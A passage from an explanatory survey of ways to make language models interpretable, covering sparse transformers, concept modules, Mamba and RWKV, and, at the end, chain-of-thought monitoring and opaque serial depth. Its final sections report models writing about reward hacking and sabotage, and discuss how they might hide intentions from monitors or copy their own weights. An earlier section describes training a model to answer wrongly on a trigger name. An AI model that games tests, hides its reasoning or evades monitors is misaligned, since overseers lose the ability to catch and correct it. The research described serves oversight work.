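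The team compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on the training text and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. They measured size mainly by counting connections, so part of this gap follows directly from building the model with fewer of them. If ten neurons feed ten others, a dense model has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one may have two or three. The smaller circuits are still easier for a person to follow. To check that the circuits are necessary, the team removed their nodes and left the rest of the model in place, which badly damaged performance.

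The circuits get harder to read as the tasks get harder. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They call the circuit for tracking a variable's type only partly interpretable. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method could scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

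With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But the team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, this time counted in nodes. The result was clear on two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun, and weaker on a third that involved deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark. The circuits also looked readable, but several checks suggested that they did not reflect how the original models worked.

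In the simplest check, the researcher used the pruning program to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model of English does this, yet pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. This circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Still, a small circuit with a low error is not enough to show that the model contains the mechanism.

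The researcher also checked how circuits generalise. In "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so pruning had found only the shortcut.

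Some nodes also changed their role. One distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the original.

This doesn't overturn OpenAI's best examples. The replication set discarded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, which a spurious circuit would be unlikely to do. The researcher blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

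Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which a researcher replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values taken from other text. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass than one that replaces the activations with an average.

In the discussion of the replication, a researcher who works on splitting up a model's parameters reported similar trouble and offered an explanation. Suppose two nodes add 3 and −3 to the score of a word, so that they cancel in the full model. If pruning discards only the second node, the first raises the word's score by 3 and looks like the reason for the prediction. The suggested remedy is to switch discarded nodes on and off in many combinations, chosen at random or by an adversary. Restoring the second node would cancel the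 first again and expose the false circuit. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* describes methods that require unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, not only all at once. These methods break up the weights of an existing model, so the demand for stricter tests doesn't by itself favour building transparency in during training.

### Labelling one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight from an unpruned model and identify the text where its predictions change. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.

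To score a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only at the tokens that $f$ picks out. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the original model's prediction error, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the error without the weight and $\text{CE}_f$ the error after this partial restoration, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}.$$

They also restore the weight only at the tokens that $f$ doesn't pick out, and call that recovery the inverse. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. For example, if removing a weight raises the error from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it where $f$ applies brings the error down to 2.3402, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.3409, the inverse is 10%. The score is then 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75. A function that applies to more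 than half of all tokens fails automatically.

For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best function predicts that the weight matters at the words "import" and "from". The function has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

A label can fit the text it came from by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each label on new text. In the strictest version of this test, a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples reliably passes. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

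| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (mixed text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share a design and a training corpus. On the strict test, the share of labelled weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The ranking was the same whichever of four language models wrote the functions, although the percentages varied a lot. The abstract's range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, is higher than the strict results.

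Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros as interpretable, so they can say that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but a reader mainly wants to understand the nonzero weights. Among weights with a large effect, the share with a reliable label is higher, at roughly a quarter. The method's functions can also refer only to nearby tokens, so it will miss a weight that responds to, say, any mention of a person.

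A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, few of which matter much alone. The low score for dense models therefore shows that single weights are the wrong unit for interpreting them, but it is weak evidence about whether another unit would work. The labels are also limited because they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can still correct a coarser description. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model appears to detect numbers, but its nine input weights have separate labels, several of them for numbers with one, two or three digits.

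### Named concepts before the output

Guide Labs keeps the transformer's layers largely unchanged and adds its constraint at the end, where the final vector becomes a prediction. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by diffusion, in blocks of 64 tokens. All the Steerling-8B results reported here come from the company's own report.

To train the model on concepts, the company first made a list of them. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing 14 million distinct tags, which the company grouped into more than 33,000 concepts such as "Investing and Capital Markets". A smaller model then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text, passage by passage.

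Between the last layer and the output matrix, a concept module splits the vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \varepsilon.$$

Each activation $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly named concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is that concept's vector. The activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$ do the same for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. (It is unrelated to the residual stream.)

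The output matrix has a row $W_y$ for each possible token $y$, and the token's score is the dot product of $h$ and $W_y$. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, named concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$ to the score. Here is the calculation for the token "stock", using invented two-dimensional vectors, with $W_y = (2, 1)$.

| Part | Activation | Vector | Dot product with (2, 1) | Contribution |
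|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | 0.9 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| "Risk" | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Residual | none | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score is 3.6. Taking "Investing" out of the sum and changing nothing else would lower it by exactly 2.25.

The parts add up exactly to $h$ because the residual makes up any difference, so they would do so even if the concepts were random. With the residual included, the module reconstructs the original vector, and the prediction is the same as it would have been without the split. The explanation also starts very late in the computation. It shows that "Investing" had an activation of 0.9 but not how the layers below produced that number, and Guide Labs says explicitly that it doesn't claim the whole model is understandable.

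Whether the parts mean anything therefore depends on how the company trains them. One term in the loss compares the named activations with the labels. Another penalizes overlap between the unnamed concepts and the named ones. The training program also blanks out part of the residual at random, 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't rely on the residual too much. Early in training, the program feeds the output matrix the correct concepts from the labels, then gradually switches to the model's own predictions.

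### Whether the labels drive the model

A network can learn to produce the right labels and still base its predictions on information the labels don't describe. This could happen in Steerling-8B in two ways. The named concepts might be accurate but contribute little, while the unnamed ones contribute most of the prediction. Or a named concept might contribute a lot because it contains information its name leaves out. Guide Labs calls this concept leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would still correctly predict the effect of removing such a concept, but someone relying on the name would misunderstand the reason for that effect.

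The company's headline measure doesn't settle the first worry, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. It is calculated by adding up the sizes of the three contributions and taking the share that comes from concepts, which averages 87.6%. In the example above, concepts account for 3.35 out of 3.6, or 93%, but named concepts account for only 76%. The measure would still be 93% if the named concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 3.25.

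Steering is a better test, since increasing a concept that drives the model should change the text. The results after the main training run were poor. When Guide Labs added concept vectors to the hidden states in the layers before the module, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active at any strength. One possible reason is that the model detects a concept with one set of weights and writes it with another, so adding the written vector needn't trigger the detector. Guide Labs' explanation is that training had not included such additions.

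When steering worked, it often damaged the writing. A language model rated the text on scales from 0 to 2, and steered text scored 1.07 for containing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality, which was better overall.

The company then trained the model to respond to these additions, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This shows that training can link a concept's vector to the text, and that the earlier training on labels hadn't reliably done so.

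Some evidence suggests that the names fit. Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept's vector raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5. In a study of the concept list, people saw words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it. They gave the company's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. But a concept can raise the right tokens and still leak other information. For instance, a direct test for leakage could check whether someone can predict gender from the "sports" activation in passages that are equally about sport.

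### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs claims that its models become more interpretable as they grow. It trained many small models with the concept module, both standard transformers and diffusion models, and tracked four measures: how well the model predicts the labels, how separate the named and unnamed concepts are, how much the concepts contribute, and how well the names fit. All four improved with more computing power. The fitted curves explain between half and three quarters of the variation, so individual models often differ from the trend.

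The trend from these small runs held up reasonably well in Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them. The concepts contributed 87.6%, against a predicted 91.9%, and the names scored 3.77, against a predicted 3.87. Separation was better than predicted. However, some results got worse as the large model trained for longer. The score for names peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and ended at 3.73, and the named and unnamed concepts became more entangled towards the end.

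"More interpretable" here means better on these four measures, and the training rewards three of them more or less directly. None of them shows whether the layers that produce the concepts become easier to understand.

### What building it in has cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference arises because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its block-multiplying units and only about 60 trillion with its other units. The team thinks better software could reduce this extra computation but not eliminate it, and that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

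The accuracy lost to sparsity may also depend on how much a model has to learn. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used a milder setting, with 75% of the weights at zero. Small models kept strong accuracy on a narrow family of tasks, but average accuracy fell when training covered a wider range.

Gao and colleagues have tried to get some of the benefit with less compute by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Learned maps, called bridges, translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The researchers changed the channel that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The dense and sparse models had only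 four layers, and the team presents the results as preliminary. They hope to apply bridges to a narrow but important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception.

Steerling-8B shows that a much larger model can include a concept module, which makes up about 4% of its parameters. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any gap is due to the concept module and how much to less training.

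The small-scale runs are a cleaner comparison, because Guide Labs trained the same designs with and without the module. It concludes that the module makes text prediction slightly worse, by an amount that stays constant with scale. This conclusion rests on only four levels of computing power for each design, and the fits look somewhat unreliable, since they imply that models with the module would eventually predict text better than models without it. Guide Labs warns that the curves are probably too steep, because the long concept list overburdens the smallest models.

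The clearest sign of a trade-off came when Guide Labs left out the residual in tests at 1 billion parameters. Concepts then accounted for 100% of every prediction by construction, but the model lost enough ability that the company put the residual back.

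## The view that models without attention can be read at least as well

Sparse weights and concept modules leave attention in place, but some researchers would remove it. A few think attention is a main reason transformers are hard to interpret, so a model without it should be easier to understand. Most researchers who have studied the internals of Mamba and RWKV claim only that the tools built for transformers also work on these models and often find the same things.

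### Is attention what makes transformers obscure?

Every attention head in every layer computes a separate weight for each pair of tokens. Anyone can plot one head's weights, but Zhang (2025) argues in *Attention Is Not What You Need* that nobody can summarize the weights of all the heads in a small set of quantities that describe the whole model.

Zhang's replacement for attention is called a Grassmann flow. A layer shrinks each token's vector to 32 numbers and pairs the token with others at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 positions away. (The paper says these are later positions, but a model that could see the next token would have almost nothing left to predict, so the code presumably uses earlier ones.) For a pair of shrunken vectors $u$ and $v$, the layer computes

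$$p_{ij} = u_i v_j - u_j v_i \quad \text{for every } i < j.$$

If the vectors had only three numbers each, $u = (1, 0, 2)$ and $v = (0, 1, 1)$ would give $p_{12} = 1$, $p_{13} = 1$ and $p_{23} = -2$. Replacing $v$ with $u + v = (1, 1, 3)$ gives the same three values, because they describe the plane that contains both vectors rather than the vectors themselves. With 32 numbers per vector, there are 496 such values. The layer converts them back to full width and blends them into the token's vector. Zhang hopes that researchers can follow these planes from layer to layer with geometric tools.

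A large number of attention weights can still be easy to describe, which weakens the argument. On a text of 1,000 tokens, an attention head produces about half a million weights, but a short rule may account for nearly all of them, as it does for an induction head. The Grassmann flow also produces many values. On 128 tokens, a single pair per token gives about 63,000 values in each layer (many of them redundant), while the four attention heads in Zhang's comparison transformer give about 33,000 weights. The number of attention weights grows faster with text length, so it is larger on longer texts. The Grassmann design also keeps the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't solve the problem of neurons with several meanings.

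Zhang ran very small experiments, training models with 13 to 18 million parameters on a small collection of text. The 12-layer version reached a perplexity of 261.1, which is 11% worse than the 235.2 of a transformer of similar size. A perplexity of 235 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 235 equally likely tokens, so neither network had learned much worth interpreting. In a second test, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the new design scored 85.4% and a transformer layer 85.1%, but both were additions to DistilBERT, which is a transformer. Zhang argues that the design is interpretable but does not test this, and lists studies of how the planes relate to the model's behaviour as future work.

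### Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a model from the company Pathway. The model often comes up as an alternative to the transformer, but it uses linear attention, a form of attention that leaves out the softmax. It therefore tests what happens when a designer simplifies attention rather than removing it, and keeps activations sparse.

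The model has a very large number of neurons (32,768 in a version with about 25 million parameters), and all its layers share the same weights. Activations can't be negative, and in a typical training run only about 5% of them end up above zero for any token. The model's memory of the text amounts to a table of connection strengths between neurons, which the team calls synapses. When neuron $i$ is active and neuron $j$ then becomes active, the connection grows by the product of their activations:

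$$\sigma_{ij} \leftarrow \sigma_{ij} + y_i x_j.$$

Activations of 2 and 3 would strengthen it by 6. The version that runs on ordinary AI chips stores a compressed form of this table, and the researchers reconstruct the full table to study it.

They trained a model on translations of European Parliament debates and searched its table for connections that separate sentences about a topic from other sentences. One connection grew stronger when the text named a currency, whether in English ("British Pound") or French ("livre sterling"). To check this, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. The connection was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs of one sentence from each group.

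This is decent evidence that the connection tracks the topic, but weak evidence for the architecture's interpretability. The team picked the connection out of an enormous table and didn't run the same search on a transformer, where they might well have found a currency neuron. They also only recorded the connection's strength and didn't change it to see whether the translation changed.

In a rougher test, Kosowski and colleagues took two copies of an English–Spanish model, trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese, and joined them by placing their neurons side by side without any more training. The joint model translated French into English almost as well as the French specialist, with a loss of 0.40 against the specialist's 0.36. This suggests the neurons were separable enough to keep working when joined. They were not separable enough to keep French apart from Portuguese,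 since from English into French the joint model's loss was 0.77 against 0.31, and it mixed the languages within a sentence.

Pathway now emphasises other advantages. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, about a 150-million-parameter version of its model that reasons in hidden states. She considers a written chain of thought a poor way to reason.

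### An attention table for Mamba

The case for the more modest claim starts with algebra. Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to recover something very similar from its recurrence. Starting from an empty state, they substitute each step into the next, as in the three-token formula given earlier. For any step $t$ this gives

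$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j\,x_j.$$

When $j = t$, the bracket is empty and counts as 1. Everything in front of $x_j$ is the weight that output $t$ gives to token $j$. In the earlier example, where the state is a single number with $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$, the weights over three steps are:

| Output | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
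| $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Inputs of 8, 4 and 2 would therefore give $y_3 = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6$.

In this table, $C_t$ acts as a query and $B_j$ as a key. But there is no softmax, so the weights don't have to be positive or add up to 1 (the last row adds up to 1.75). The product of the $A$ terms has no counterpart in ordinary attention. If the third token begins a new topic and Mamba sets $A_3$ to 0.01 in response, the last row becomes 0.005, 0.01 and 1, and the first two tokens are almost gone from the state. An attention head could still attend to them later if a query matched their keys.

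Mamba also has far more tables to look at, one for every channel, meaning every number in the vector that the layer processes. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba image model with 384 channels to a similar transformer with three heads per layer. Each channel's table is itself a sum of several others, and they put the total at about a thousand times the transformer's. To draw one picture, they average over the channels, which can cause positive and negative weights to cancel. Even so, their maps of which parts of an image mattered did about as well on standard tests as maps from transformers of similar size.

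The formula is exact for the recurrence, but a Mamba layer also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and a gate, which multiplies the recurrence's output. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of image models, lists the gate, the activation function and the selective recurrence as obstacles to tracing an output back to its inputs, and notes that few studies have examined Mamba in this way. The connection to attention is tighter in Mamba-2. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), the work on Mamba-2 turned the link between state-space models and linear attention into a formal equivalence.

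### What carried over in 2024

The first broad test of interpretability tools built for transformers on recurrent models, by Paulo and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They tried three methods on Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV models with up to 7 billion.

To steer the models, they averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and answers that didn't, and added the average to the residual stream. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer trained on the same text. Steering also had a weaker but more consistent effect on RWKV than on Llama 2.

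The tuned lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into a guess at the next token, worked much as it does in transformers, and its guesses improved with each layer. In the last experiment, the team trained Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice" still picked out the right answers in prompts with "Bob". They scored above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, even on questions harder than those they were trained on.

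All three methods work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have, so it is not very surprising that the methods carried over from the transformer. For the same reason, they reveal little about the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues also steered RWKV's state directly, using a vector computed by contrasting an instruction to use French with one to write in English. They added the vector once, just before the reply, and the model wrote its story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

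### The same features, and a similar circuit

The same interpretability tools can work on two models that have learned quite different things. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared what a transformer (Pythia, 160 million parameters) and a Mamba model (130 million parameters) had learned. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of each model.

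They then ran both models on a million tokens. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations rose and fell with it most closely. The average correlation of these best matches was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For comparison, they repeated the search with a second Pythia, trained from a different random start, and got 0.76. A second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia gave 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same architecture. RWKV gave similar but slightly lower results.

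The comparison slightly favors Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave the search twice as many candidates for each match. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark, and two competent models of the same text would almost certainly both have those. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A match also shows only that two features are active on the same text, not that the models use them for the same purpose.

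Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for a circuit. They studied how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, predicting B after A B … A. Transformers do this with a previous-token head and an induction head. The researchers replaced Mamba's recurrent state at one layer with the state from a run in which a different token had followed the first A. At layer 17, this lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 points, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state at layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and doing so at most other layers had almost none.

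Next they tested when B enters that state. Inside the layer, the convolution comes before the recurrence. Altering the convolution's output at B changed nothing, but altering it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. Altering the convolution's input at A or at B also lowered the score, by 8 to 15 points. The convolution therefore merges A and B with the token that follows them, and the merged information enters the state at that token. If a text begins "Marie Curie won", Mamba stores the link between "Marie" and "Curie" when it reads "won". When "Marie" appears again, the model retrieves "Curie" from the state.

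Mamba's algorithm is recognisably the transformer's, since both models store a token together with the one before it and look the pair up later. But Mamba stores the pair later than the transformer does, so a researcher who examined its state update at "Curie", where the transformer stores the pair, would find nothing and might conclude that Mamba had no such circuit. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a task about which of two people receives an object, and they don't know why it develops. They judged the two circuits similar by inspection and had no numerical measure of the similarity.

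### How Mamba recalls a fact

Setting one entry in the hidden-attention table to zero cuts the connection between two tokens. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did this on 672 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the main comparison completed correctly. They cut connections to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The models were GPT-2 and several versions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, mostly with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

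In every model, the answer became much less likely when the last token could not receive information from the subject ("Beats Music") in the layers somewhat past the middle. Earlier research had found the same in transformers, so this part of the account also fit these models well.

The models differed in other ways. GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and the Mamba models did not. GPT-2 also needed the words for the relation ("is owned by") in its early layers, while the Mamba models needed them in late ones. Llama 3 and Mistral behaved like GPT-2, so the difference does seem to depend on the architecture. The strangest result was that cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this.

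The delay Wang and colleagues found may explain some of this. If Mamba stores information about "Music" when it processes "is", then cutting off the relation words also removes some of its information about the subject. The knockout experiment can't distinguish the two possibilities because it leaves the convolution running.

Endy and colleagues also used the learned rate at which each of Mamba's channels forgets, which transformers don't have. A channel that keeps 90% of its signal at every token ($A = 0.9$) has about 35% left after ten tokens, while one with $A = 0.1$ has practically none. The team sorted the channels by this rate and cut the subject off in only a third of them at a time. Cutting it off in the third that forget slowest did almost as much damage as cutting it off in all of them, and cutting it off in the third that forget fastest did very little. So one can tell roughly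 from Mamba's weights, without running a prompt, which channels carry facts across a sentence. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a recurrent model can be easier to read than a transformer in some respect.

### Turning up one layer

Understanding a model better should make it easier to improve. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports such an improvement in state-space models, although it describes them as more opaque than transformers because they lack the neurons and attention heads that researchers know how to study.

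The team measured how each layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba uses its parameters and found a spike at layer 20 of 24, which they interpret as a bottleneck. They then looked in that layer for directions whose activity varies strongly as the model updates its state, and tested each by switching it off. Without retraining the model, they multiplied the activity of the 435 most important directions by 5 and that of another 155 by 2. They repeated this on other models, choosing the layer and directions separately for each. The average gain across seven state-space models and six benchmarks was 8.27%.

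"Bottleneck" is too narrow a term, since 668 of the layer's 768 directions met the team's criterion and the intervention amplifies 590 of them. This is closer to amplifying the whole layer than to adjusting a mechanism that someone understands. The paper's figures also conflict. The text gives a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but a table of control experiments lists the same accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering. In those controls, the choice of layer did matter, because amplifying any of the four neighbouring layers the team tried lowered accuracy to between 59% and 69%.

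The team also trained a modified Mamba from scratch to relieve the bottleneck, and it did better on most of their tests. They made seven changes at once, including adding some sparse attention, and tested none of them separately, so it is unclear which one helped.

### Small models, and models that nobody has tested

Methods that need only a residual stream have carried over best to models without attention. Circuit explanations have carried over in outline, but researchers have to recheck where and when each step happens. No experiment so far has shown that removing attention makes a model easier to interpret overall.

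Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The feature comparison and the search for the bottleneck used Mamba with 130 million parameters, and none of the recurrent models in these studies had more than about 7 billion. Nobody has compared features in models large enough to show whether the match between architectures gets better or worse with scale. It could get worse, because simple features match best and larger models presumably have more of the complex ones. It could get better if larger models converge on the same solutions.

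Recurrent layers have also changed. *Mamba-3* describes newer forms of linear attention that use a "delta rule", which corrects what the state already holds instead of just adding to it. The algebra still gives a table of weights, but each channel no longer has a single rate of forgetting, so the method that sorted Mamba's channels would need to be replaced.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns hybrids, which are how developers use recurrent layers at scale. All the recurrent language models in these comparisons had to carry everything through their states. In a hybrid, the attention layers can retrieve a name or a fact directly from the earlier text, so the recurrent layers may learn to do something quite different. A researcher studying a large hybrid such as Nemotron 3 Ultra could start with the same tools, but would have little reason to expect information about a sentence's subject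 to follow the same path as in a small Mamba.

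## The view that transformers are easier to oversee because they must write out long reasoning

If a model writes down its plans before it acts, people may be able to catch it misbehaving without understanding its neurons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when current models exploit a flaw in a test or sabotage a task, they often write this in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second program can read this text and block the action or alert a person.

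The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this openness comes partly from the transformer's architecture, so a different design might lose it.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, say 60. Attention can carry a result from layer 20 at one token into layer 21 at a later token, then into layer 22 at a token after that, but this chain must end at layer 60. A longer text lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps.

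In a transformer with 60 layers, the result of one pass can return to the first layer only as a written token. Writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. Any line of reasoning that needs more than 60 layers in sequence must therefore pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory.

The argument so far follows from the transformer's design. Two further claims, both about how models behave in practice, must also hold for it to support the view that transformers are easier to oversee.

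This view depends on people being able to understand what the model writes. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, but Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because they first learned language by imitating human text. They also point out that reasoning models are rewarded for good final answers, while the chain of thought usually isn't scored directly. Training therefore puts less pressure on a model to hide bad intentions there than in its answers. This could change if developers start rewarding chains of thought that look harmless, or if much more training on final answers makes the writing drift away from normal English.

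The other claim is that the most dangerous behaviour needs long reasoning. This seems plausible for a sophisticated cyberattack, or for a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer. But some harmful acts take little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes decisions. In those cases a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much monitoring has succeeded so far because of this tendency and how much because of necessity. The difference matters because a model could lose the tendency, for example if developers penalize long chains of thought.

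### Counting the steps between readable points

The number of layers is a rough measure of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, since some kinds of layer may do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation with no step that a person can read.

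To calculate it, they break a network into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path, not the total number of operations. The depth of a network $f$ is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same outputs:

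$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. Without the size limit, a giant table of the answers to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

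| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the products | Apply ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the circuit can add both pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding 4,096 numbers this way takes 12 steps, and adding a million takes 20. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of how many numbers are added, so making a network much wider or its text much longer adds little depth.

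Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a language model's tokens as readable and the computation between them as opaque. A transformer's opaque serial depth is therefore that of a single pass through its layers, however many tokens it writes. They calculated upper bounds on this depth by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, in terms of $T$, the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Bound | Bound at the maximum text length |
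|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps even in the largest. (Most Gemma 3 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so text length affects only the others.)

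### How depth grows in other designs

The formula for each architecture shows how quickly its depth would grow as developers scale it up. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the width of the residual stream. The last column gives the depth for 60 layers, 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. These numbers ignore constant factors, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

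| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | about 1,700 |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ | about 1.2 million |
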